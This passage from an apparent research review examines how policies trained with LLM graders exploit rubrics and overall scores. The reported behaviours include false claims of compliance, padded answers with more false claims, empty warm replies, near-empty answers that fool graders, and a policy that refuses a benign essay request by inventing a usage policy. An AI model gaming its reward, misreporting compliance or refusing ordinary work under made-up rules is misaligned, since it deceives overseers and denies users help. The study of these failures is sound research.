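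The table describes the policies after GRPO training. The first two columns are counts out of 541 IFEval replies, and the third is a count out of 1,200 replies from MulDimIF, another test of instruction following. The last column is the failure rate on MulDimIF's capitalization rules.

| Source of the reward | Ends with a summary or self-assessment | Of these, explicitly claims compliance | Claims compliance on MulDimIF | Fails capitalization rules |
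|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10 | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| ReVeR, first version | 15 | 2 | 20 | 7% |
| ReVeR, second version | 23 | 2 | 25 | 4% |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM claimed compliance in 19% of its MulDimIF replies while breaking most of the capitalization rules. On IFEval, it followed every instruction in 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1% before training. A looser check, which also accepts a reply if it passes without its first line, last line or emphasis marks, gave 75.4%. Much of the decline therefore came from what the policy added around its answers.

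Before policy training, Rubric-ARM looked like the better of the two pairwise graders, picking the preferred reply 66.3% of the time on average across a set of benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for Rubric-RM. This accuracy on fixed pairs of replies didn't predict which grader would produce a policy that claims its own replies meet the rubric.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that separate marks cause echoing. The policy that claimed compliance most often was trained with a grader that gives no separate marks, while the policy trained with the grader that marks every item made few such claims. The pairwise format alone doesn't explain the claims either, since the Rubric-RM policy rarely made them on IFEval. The graders also differed in size, training and rubrics, and Liu and Wang trained each policy only once. A grader with a list to consult may reward claims of compliance whether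 or not it marks each item.

One plausible reason for ReVeR's results is that it has access to a program. A reply that claims to have fewer than 100 words can't change the program's word count. But no program can check whether a reply respected the user's choice, so for items like this, which matter most in supportive conversation, ReVeR has to judge by reading the reply, as the other graders do.

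### Which items improve first

If a policy learns the easiest ways to earn points, items about wording and format should improve before items about substance. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a small training run that fits this pattern. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on 402 prompts from AdvancedIF with expert-written rubrics of about seven items each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. Items about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some items about content and facts remained unresolved.

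The researchers call this breakdown exploratory. They sorted the items by keyword and calculated each category's pass rate from only four groups of replies per checkpoint. The overall gain was also small. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, which they chose using those same prompts. When they generated new replies and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. Later in training, even the original grader's scores fell, to 0.629 by step 45, so the policy did not simply keep getting better at scoring well with its grader.

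A policy can improve on style items by meeting them, as when it writes short paragraphs for a user who asked for them. The concern is with rubrics that add stylistic and substantive items into a single score, because the total can rise while the substance stays the same.

A second experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch shows this more clearly, although it involved no reinforcement learning. They had Llama 3.1 8B review ten scientific papers and graded the reviews on ten items. Another model then used the failed items to rewrite Llama's instructions, and the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. Yet Llama still invented details in 40% to 60% of its reviews, despite new instructions to check the source. The share of reviews that met the conciseness item also fell from 100% to 50%.

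Yuan and colleagues trained an emotional-support model with reinforcement learning, which improved its persona consistency, including tone and voice, more than its empathy, although empathy had more room to improve. This may be because a consistent voice is easier to produce than an accurate understanding of the user. The study didn't test for echoing, so it is only a rough parallel that suggests where to look for it.

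### Making an award depend on evidence

Fan and Yoon changed the grader so that it gives three scores between 0 and 1 for each item. Satisfaction is whether the reply fulfills the requirement. Coverage is whether the required information or action is present at all, and support is whether the reply and the permitted evidence back it up. The lowest of the three becomes the item's score:

item score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

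Suppose the grader gives the reply about the stent 0.9 for satisfaction, 0 for coverage and 0.6 for support. Averaging these scores would give the reply half credit for a question it doesn't include, while taking the minimum gives it none. Coverage alone isn't enough, because a reply that states the wrong sample size covers the subject but doesn't satisfy the item.

The full method adds several other safeguards. It caps the reward at a score for how well supported the reply's claims are overall, and it can cut the reward by up to half if the reply is off topic, incoherent or padded. A small separate model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the reply. If the reply merely says that it covers treatment thoroughly, the model can't use that statement to answer a question about treatment. Between stages of training, the method rewords ambiguous items and gives more weight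 to the kinds of items the policy often fails.

In tests with a four-billion-parameter model, removing the three-score check and the cap on unsupported claims lowered the full method's score by 1.22 points from 13.02 on difficult health conversations, and by 2.59 points from 26.35 on questions about dental X-rays. These contributions are modest but useful, although each configuration was trained only once. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 76.8% accuracy with the method, compared with 70.0% with ordinary GRPO. However, a variant of GRPO that kept the original grading reached 76.6%, so the gain over ordinary GRPO isn't good evidence that preventing vacuous credit helped.

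Taking the minimum also has a weakness. The same grader gives all three scores in one response, so one misreading can raise all of them, much like the halo effect in essay scoring. Fan and Yoon don't report repeating the deletion test with the new grader, which would have shown how much of the problem remained.

For reply E, the three scores would probably help with the concrete step, since E contains no step for the grader to find. They would help less with respect for her choice. E includes "I fully respect your autonomy" and nothing that contradicts it, so all three scores could be high. Asking the grader to quote its evidence has the same limit, because the grader can quote the echo. Wang and colleagues, who required such quotes, also told the grader not to credit bare claims of correctness or compliance, but E's sentence expresses an attitude toward the user, not a claim about the reply.

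The multiple-choice check may adapt better. A reader who sees only reply A can say what it suggests doing before sending the message, but one who sees only E can't. The check would catch empty advice, though it wouldn't show whether the advice was right for her.

Other defenses change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training, and describes another method that leaves out a random selection of items at every step. Leaving items out reduces the reward for each stock phrase, but a phrase with almost no downside can still earn points whenever its item is present. Penalties for self-praise, like those He and colleagues added, would also not apply to E, which contains no self-praise.

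### Wording and splitting the items

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) give advice on writing items that are harder to exploit, based on a set of 1,000 training prompts with 10 to 40 items each. They work at Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written rubrics.

They advise writing items around what the user is trying to do rather than the literal words of the request. In their example, a user wants to get better at Spanish but can already easily summarize a Spanish economics article. Lists of beginner vocabulary would score well on a rubric based on the literal request but would help this user little. Rubric writers therefore read several replies and restate the user's intent in their own words before writing any items.

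In the sister example, "respects her choice" describes a quality of the reply. An author who began with the user's intent might notice that she has asked for help with a decision, and write "helps her decide whether to send the message without pressing her either way." E would fail this item because it gives her no help. This item is close to a principle, so it leaves the grader more to interpret, and graders could disagree about whether B's suggestion to wait until morning counts as pressure. Making the item easier to mark, for example by changing it to "tells the user that the decision is hers," would again reward a stock phrase.

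Mehta and colleagues also warn against splitting items too finely, because literal splitting can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong. They recommend the smallest unit that is still meaningful. Suppose a rubric writer splits "offers a step that fits her situation" into "offers a step" and "refers to her situation." A reply that says quarrels between sisters are painful and recommends a breathing exercise would earn both items. Neither item requires the step to fit her situation, so the reply gets credit even though the exercise has nothing to do with her message. Splitting can still help when an item is too broad to grade reliably, so the researchers also recommend breaking such items into concrete parts.

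Third, they recommend testing the grader before training. The author marks a reply by hand and checks that the grader agrees, then edits the reply so that the correct mark changes and checks that the grader's mark changes too. One item requiring a poem to avoid alliteration failed this test because the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration. The author fixed the item by specifying the kind of alliteration that poets use.

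A developer could use the same procedure to look for echoing in supportive conversation. One edit would add "I fully respect your autonomy, but you really shouldn't send this" to a reply that leaves the decision to the user. The reply should then lose its mark for respecting the user's choice. Another edit would add "I fully respect your autonomy" to a reply that tells the user what to do, and the mark should stay at zero. The test doesn't require data on how users fared afterwards, but someone still has to decide what the right mark is. It also covers only the phrases its author thinks of, and a policy will produce many more during training.

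After Mehta and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model, it met 73.4% of items on held-out prompts, up from 57.9%. They compared replies from before and after training to look for ones that satisfied items in wording but not in substance, and found no systematic decline in quality. This is weak evidence that echoing was absent, because the check was qualitative and they report no counts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a simple phrase search flagged three quarters of one policy's replies.

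The model also improved by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. These gains would be hard to explain if it had learned only to get high scores from its training grader. The AdvancedIF result is not fully independent, though, because He and colleagues hired Surge to produce that benchmark's prompts and rubrics. Both benchmarks also use language models as graders, so a phrase that misleads one grader could mislead another.

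## How a reply can meet the whole list and still be worse

A better grader should be harder to fool with stock phrases and claims of compliance. In May 2026, Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which examines how much a better grader helps. With one, the policy earned far fewer undeserved points. But when judging without the rubric, three leading models still preferred the policy's replies from before training to those from after it. The experiments used medical and scientific questions, so applying the results to supportive conversation is an inference.

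### Two training graders and a panel

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from RubricHub, a collection with automatically generated rubrics. They used 16 replies per question and took the reward from either a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. They trained once for each combination of two subjects and two graders, making four runs with otherwise identical settings.

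A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same items with the same instructions, but their marks were not used in the reward. Before training, the researchers compared each candidate grader's marks with the panel's majority marks on the untrained model's replies.

| Training grader | Agrees with panel, medicine | Agrees with panel, science | Undeserved credit, medicine | Undeserved credit, science |
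|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The researchers also compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 marks per subject. On a 100-point measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader, scored just over 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, the panel members were hardly better than GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the awards the panel rejected may have been correct.

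### Awards that the panel rejects

As the policy changes, the training grader starts to credit items that it didn't credit before. The exploitation rate is the share of these new awards that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = new awards rejected by the whole panel ÷ all new awards

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Late in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel judged about two of every three new awards undeserved. The rate leaves out items that the policy already met, so it doesn't measure how much of the total score was undeserved. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a broader measure, the share of all items that the training grader credits and a stronger grader rejects.

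In the medical run with the weaker grader, the policy's score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, although the training grader's score peaked much later. The policy's HealthBench score, which GPT-4.1 assigned, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, but about a fifth of that gain was gone by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader reached 0.32 on HealthBench and kept nearly all of its improvement. The exploitation rate also climbed by about 25 points under GPT-4o-mini for larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

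To find out how the grader went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe each rejected award in one sentence and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Three kinds of mistake recurred, and each is easy to picture in the sister example:

- The grader credits an item with several requirements after checking only one. An item such as "suggests a step and explains why it suits her" would be met by the step alone.
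- The grader treats something implied as if the reply had stated it, as GPT-4o did with the suicide-risk check in Cai and colleagues' study.
- The grader accepts a related idea or the right general topic, as with Fan and Yoon's reply that never asked where the patient lived.

In ordinary training, a grader can have several weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a grader. They can then see when the policy begins to exploit a bias, and measure how easily it finds the bias separately from how much it can gain from it.

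### A warning signal in the policy's own probabilities

A developer who could afford to run three frontier models throughout training would probably use one of them as the grader. Scale AI's researchers therefore propose a signal that needs no outside grader, the self-internalization gap.

They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write replies that follow the items. They then calculate the log-probability the policy assigns to those replies, once with the rubric in its instructions and once with only the user's question. The gap is the difference between the two values. It shrinks if training teaches the policy to do what the rubric requires without being shown the rubric.

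The gap kept shrinking with the stronger grader, but with the weaker one it stopped shrinking and then widened, even though replies were getting longer and the training reward looked healthy. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with absolute correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical runs with the weaker grader, the gap was smallest at the checkpoint where the panel's score peaked for the two smaller policies, and 75 steps before the peak for the largest.

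In the same measurements, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the policy's score above 0.38. The policy could apparently do most of what the items required when it was given them, but it couldn't identify on its own which ones applied to a given question.

The gap is measured against the rubric, so it can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric but not that the rubric is a bad target.

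### A correct grader and an incomplete list

In the second part of the study, the researchers took 500 questions and compared the untrained model's replies with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it. On 304 of the 432 questions where neither method produced a tie, the panel preferred the trained policy when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't.

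The judges without the rubric also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the averages.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

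These judges had instructions that named the five qualities, emphasized factual correctness, and ranked a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That ranking describes the trained policy's weakness fairly well and may have widened the margin. Still, all three judges' scores showed the same pattern, and the loss of conciseness is too large for a hint about errors to explain. The next section discusses how far to trust judges who have no rubric.

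The overall rating fell less when the training grader was stronger. In a comparison of all four runs, whose figures differ slightly from those in the table, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker grader and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even in the science run with the stronger grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

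### Ninety percent of the weight on things to include

Presence items reward a reply for containing something, while absence items penalize something undesirable or require that it not appear. A language model sorted the 12,956 items in the rubrics for the 500 questions. Those it classed as presence items carried 90.2% of the weight, those it classed as absence items carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. The next table shows how often the policy met each kind before and after training.

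| What the item checks | Type | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several things | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
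| Leaves out something undesirable | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers, which fit nearly any medical answer, improved most, though they carried little weight. Specific statements carried far more weight in total, but the policy needs the relevant knowledge to make them.

The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The researchers compared each question with itself at different points in training, because hard questions have both low scores and many errors, which would otherwise hide any link between higher scores and more errors. Replies that met more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting absence items had no such relation to length. The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how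 many presence items a reply met. This suggests that false claims increased because replies made more claims overall, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

The researchers stress that these are correlations. They never trained a policy on a rubric with a different balance of items, so the imbalance is only a plausible cause of the decline. They also trained each configuration only once, and the panel could miss the same problems that the training graders miss.

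On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and its replies grew 1.7 times longer instead of 2.8 times. The smaller increase in length seems a likelier reason for the smaller drop than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where absence items carry 22.5% of the weight. The researchers consider the drop consistent with that balance, but the policy never trained on those rubrics and these judges never saw them, so the balance can't explain why the judges found less to dislike.

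### Paying only for what can be measured

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) described this problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* models workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. For example, critics argue that if a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers will drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a bonus affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention. When duties compete for attention, workers give more to those the bonus covers and less to the rest.

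Their strongest result concerns a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide them, and that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the contractor completely neglects the unmeasured duties. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then gives the contractor a reason to spend every hour on it. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even though the owner values punctuality and can measure it.

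In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that firms typically do best to avoid strong financial incentives. He pointed to the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the result to rewards for AI systems. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers, so it may be better to reward speed less than the designer could, or not at all. Similarly, deleting a rubric item can improve the replies even if the item describes something good. "Mentions outside support" is a candidate for deletion, since the user with the angry message might benefit from a counselor but would hardly benefit from having one suggested every evening.

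*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a model that can be used to build a small numerical example. Suppose the user's benefit is the sum of a reply's scores for practical advice, information about support, restraint and good timing. No score can be negative, and the four compete because their squares can add up to at most 100. The rubric lists only the first two qualities.

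| Point in training | Each listed quality | Each unlisted quality | Rubric score | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Best for the user | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| Highest rubric score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Training helps at first because the policy starts out giving too little advice. After the second row, the benefit falls while the rubric score keeps rising, so the decline can't be detected from the score alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, if training settles on a final state, every unlisted quality ends up at its minimum. Actual training usually stops well short of that, and the GRPO settings in the medical runs also included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. In those runs, conciseness fell by half rather than to the bottom of the scale.

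A contractor's duties compete for limited hours. A policy can always write another paragraph, but the user's attention is limited, and some qualities conflict more directly, since a reply can't both add a suggestion and leave it out. Other qualities don't compete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus is more attractive when work on the measured duty makes the unmeasured one easier. An item that requires a reply to use what the user has said about the three drafts might have this effect, because a policy that learns to draw on the history may also judge better what suits the moment. An item that requires a sentence about counselors can be met without such understanding.

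None of this by itself favors principles over lists. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the same distortion arises under any evaluation that covers fewer dimensions than quality has, including Constitutional AI. Their argument is purely theoretical and assumes that a grader measures a fixed set of dimensions. If they are right, a holistic grader is better only where it responds to qualities nobody listed.

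### Restraint, timing and things left unsaid

The policy could start from reply B and keep adding to it, telling the user that the decision is hers, recommending a counselor, offering three tips for wording the message, suggesting a walk before bed and mentioning a helpline. Each addition is sincere and correct, and a flawless grader would give the reply all 12 points. The question about what she wants her sister to do is still there, but it is now in the middle of a page that she may not finish at eleven at night. This is the same problem as in the medical result, though without the false claims. Nobody has measured whether training produces it in supportive conversation.

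Some qualities that make a conversation beneficial, such as restraint, are difficult to write as presence items. A rubric can reward brevity, but reply D, the curt instruction to wait until morning, is the shortest of the four original replies and arguably the worst.

A reply can also meet an item at the wrong time. B's question may be useful tonight, after three drafts, but it would have been intrusive on the first evening, when the user only wanted to say how hurt she was. Under an item such as "asks what she wants to achieve", the question would earn the same credit on both evenings. Adding "at a suitable moment" accounts for timing, but the grader must then judge whether she is ready, which the grader in ESC-Judge could do barely better than chance.

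Reliance on a chatbot builds up over many conversations. Every reply over two weeks could encourage the user to talk to friends, and earn the rubric's point for it, while the user gradually spends more evenings with the chatbot instead of those friends. A grader that reads one reply at a time would miss this change.

A good listener might also decline to give an opinion of the sister, or stop after a question so that the user can work out the answer herself. A grader that must quote evidence before it awards a point can't credit a reply for wisely leaving a remark out, because there is no text to quote.

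### Can absence items fill the gap?

A natural next step is to add items that penalize a reply for faults such as lecturing, piling up suggestions or inviting the user to come back tomorrow. Scale AI's researchers suggest future experiments with targeted negative items or different weights.

They also explain why rubrics contain so few such items. A rubric writer can list the facts and warnings that an answer should include, but can't foresee every way it might mislead or wander. Their results for the existing absence items are discouraging, since the policy met 51.6% of them before training and 49.6% afterward. This is a weak test, though, because those items carried less than a tenth of the weight. Training may have favored the other items, and heavier penalties might have worked better.

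The study's examples show a harder problem, which is that absence items differ in how much they cover. One says that the response "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", which a grader can check fairly easily, but it covers only one mistake that the author anticipated. Another says that the answer contains no medically incorrect statements, which covers many possible mistakes if the grader knows the medicine. For the quarrel, "doesn't call the sister jealous" is similarly narrow, while "doesn't say more than the user needs" is broad and is a holistic judgment written as a rubric item.

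Like the penalty for an unfounded claim about the sister, absence items have no effect in training when every reply in a group avoids the mistake. A reply can avoid most mistakes by saying almost nothing, so a rubric made up mostly of absence items would probably reward evasion, as Anthropic's early harmlessness training did.

Rubric items for known pitfalls work best against failures that someone has already seen. He et al. added items against self-praise after their policy had begun to praise itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives this approach some theoretical support, since it shows that training can keep benefiting the person it is meant to serve if the designer regularly revises the proxy in response to the current state. But someone or something has to notice the fault, whether the revision comes during training or before it, as in *RubricArmor*. A doctor can spot a bloated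 or mistaken answer by reading it, while growing reliance on a chatbot may take weeks to appear, and only in the user's life. Rubrics with items for known pitfalls come up again in the section on combined graders.

### The nearest experiment in supportive dialogue

A search found no experiment that compared a supportive policy trained on a list of items with one trained on a holistic judgment. In the closest match, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reward can't keep up as a person's needs change during a conversation, from reassurance to understanding to help with what to do.

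In their method, a separate model writes a new rubric at every turn. It divides the weight among three dimensions and writes specific criteria for each: understanding the user's view of the situation, recognizing her feelings, and strengthening her ability to move forward. A grader scores the reply on every criterion, and a formula averages the scores within each dimension and adds the weighted averages. The rubric might put most of the weight on feelings on the first evening of the quarrel, and on moving forward tonight. The rubric writer learned partly from 2,800 pairs of replies, with three people choosing between the replies in each pair.

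Huang and colleagues took RLVER, an existing training method that bases its reward on a simulated user's emotions, and replaced that reward with this one. The table compares policies built on the same seven-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged them on three benchmarks of emotional support and emotional intelligence. Yuan and colleagues trained the Kardia-R1 model with five fixed criteria.

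| Policy | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.1 | 42.5 | 15.4 |
| Kardia-R1, fixed criteria | 25.5 | 28.8 | 11.4 |
| RLVER, simulated emotions | 46.5 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| RLVER, new rubric every turn | 91.4 | 55.9 | 95.8 |

The rubric that changes with the conversation did best on all three benchmarks, and it also beat RLVER's usual reward with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges. Kardia-R1 improved on SentientBench but scored below the untrained model on EQBench3 and EMPA with every judge. Its fixed criteria may not be to blame, because they supplied only a third of its reward and most of its gain in empathy had come from imitation.

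The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The three dimensions come from the work behind EMPA, the benchmark with the largest gain. That gain over ordinary RLVER was about 70 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 19 with GPT-5.5. RLVER also uses an emotion score instead of a rubric, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of rewriting the rubric at each turn from the benefit of having one. The reward is still a sum of scores for what a reply does well, so it rewards restraint only if the rubric writer includes it.

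## How training exploits a holistic grader

The judges that found weaknesses in rubric-trained replies saw those replies only after training. When judging without the rubric, the panel in the Scale AI study mostly preferred the untrained policy. But the trained policy had never been rewarded for the panel's overall judgments, so it had no chance to learn what influences them.

The study therefore shows that the itemized reward failed, but not whether an overall judgment would have failed too. Testing this requires training a policy on an overall score and having a separate judge evaluate the result. Several studies have done this, mostly outside supportive conversation.

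### What sways an overall score

A rubric item limits what can earn its points. A grader may misjudge whether a reply offers a concrete step, but a friendly greeting shouldn't affect the answer. An overall score can respond to anything in the reply, including things that have nothing to do with its quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues write a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + effect of the grader's biases + noise

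The noise partly cancels over many updates but the biases don't, so training can raise the score through them as easily as through quality.

Several of these biases are well documented. *BiasScope* (2026) lists preferences for longer replies, for authoritative phrases such as "studies show", and for a particular emotional tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models also favor longer replies. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites evidence that formatting sways model graders and that they, unlike people, penalize expressions of uncertainty. Penalizing uncertainty could do harm in personal conversations. When a user describes a quarrel with their sister, the chatbot has heard only one side, so "I can't tell how your sister would take this" may be the most honest sentence in its reply.

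Instructions can offset some biases, as the Scale AI panel's instructions may have done for length. A bias toward warmth is harder to offset, because a supportive reply should be warm, and so a developer can't tell the grader to ignore warmth.

Comparing the grader with human ratings may not reveal the problem either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that graders validated against human labels inherit the flaws of those labels. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated sycophantic replies more highly, so a grader that favored flattery would have matched their ratings well.

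### A warm reply with nothing in it

Reply F keeps the sympathy of reply A and drops the advice: "It makes complete sense that you're angry after carrying this for two weeks. It shows how deeply you care about your sister. Whether to send this is your decision, and I trust you to make the right one. Whatever happens, I'm here for you."

Suppose a grader rates replies from 1 to 10 on how well they serve the user's long-term interests. It would give F a 5 on merit, because F doesn't help her decide. The table shows what happens if F's caring tone adds two points.

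| Reply | Rating on merit | Advantage | Rating with warmth bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +0.58 | 7 | +0.23 |
| B | 8 | +1.35 | 8 | +1.15 |
| D | 5 | −0.96 | 5 | −1.61 |
| F | 5 | −0.96 | 7 | +0.23 |

Training now makes F more likely, though it still favors B most. B's question about the three drafts suits only this conversation, but F's sentences would suit thousands of others and could earn the bonus in each.

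The five-item rubric from earlier would handle F better. F would score 7 out of 12, compared with 12 for A. It would get two points for acknowledging her feelings, two for respecting her choice and three for avoiding the unfounded claim. Extra warmth couldn't make up for the missing step unless it also made the grader lenient about that item.

Something like F has appeared in training. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model using a single score per conversation for the simulated user's final emotional state. With one training algorithm, the model's score on a benchmark of supportive conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2 when it wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and to 61.7 when it didn't. The researchers report that models trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you". Even so, the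 version without reasoning achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement seen with reasoning. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the benchmark, so the scores don't establish that a real person would have felt better, let alone been better off.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write the next line of everyday conversations. A grader of the same size compared each line with what the person had really said and scored it for similar meaning and complete information. The scores rose throughout training. Two human annotators then chose between the model's line and the real one in 100 samples, without knowing which was which. They chose the untrained model's line in 36.5% of comparisons, but never chose a line from the models trained on the grader's scores. Those models' replies had become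 wordy and overly accommodating, with unnecessary affirmations.

That result came from a small grader that wasn't purely holistic, because its reward added up two broad criteria. The goal was also to sound like a person, and a chatbot can benefit someone without doing that.

A grader also needs to see enough of the conversation. *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of training for emotional dialogue, compared reward models that judged whether a reply sounded human. One that did not use the context did reasonably well when tested alone, but training against it led the policy to produce natural-sounding language with poor logical consistency. A model that used the context gave a better balance. A grader that saw only reply F, without the two weeks of messages, could not detect what F had ignored.

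### Training on an overall score, then asking another judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a much larger test on general requests. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge, which gave each reply an overall score from 0 to 9. Its instructions included general rules on following the request, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and a rule against replies that try to manipulate the score. Smaller models learned to reproduce its scores, then graded replies in GRPO training for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge scored the resulting policies on 1,000 separate prompts.

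Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used a similar design in 2023 to study reward models, and found that the training score kept rising while the gold-standard score eventually fell, a pattern called overoptimization. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether graders that reason in writing before scoring would avoid it.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with gold standard before training | Gold-standard score of the policies |
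|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell later in training |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell later in training |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A grader's agreement with the gold standard, scored so that 100 is perfect, is a poor guide to how well it will hold up in training. The 14-billion-parameter grader agreed more closely than the smallest reasoning grader, but training with it gave much worse results. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning grader ended up exploiting it. Larger graders only delayed the exploitation, and penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting model didn't prevent it.

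The rubrics didn't prevent it either. The grader in the second row read a rubric written for each prompt but returned one score, so it used implicit aggregation, like Gunjal and colleagues' best variant. No grader in the experiment marked each item separately.

The replies behind the last two rows were poor despite their high scores. When a user asked for 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, an eight-billion-parameter model refused. It claimed that a usage policy forbade such writing, made up the text of that policy, and added a note approving its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its replies and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to counter this strategy, but the judge still gave high scores.

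GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, did no better as a judge in the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where it compares pairs of replies. The same policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, even though a person would have noticed immediately that it hadn't written the essay.

These findings qualify more optimistic results from fixed tests, such as the suggestion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) that a grader that reasons first is less easily swayed by a reply's length or position. That may be true of ordinary replies but not of the unusual ones a policy can learn to produce during training. The experiments by Liu and colleagues also undermine the plan of training on one model's overall score and checking the result with another model, since both models can share the same weakness.

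### Which weaknesses training finds first

The simplest exploit is an answer with almost no text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed it when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The grader was supposed to compare each answer with a reference solution, but it rewarded phrases that only announce a solution, and the policy stopped writing anything else. They then tried ten near-empty answers, some only a punctuation mark, on a range of graders. On one set of questions covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10.4%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%.

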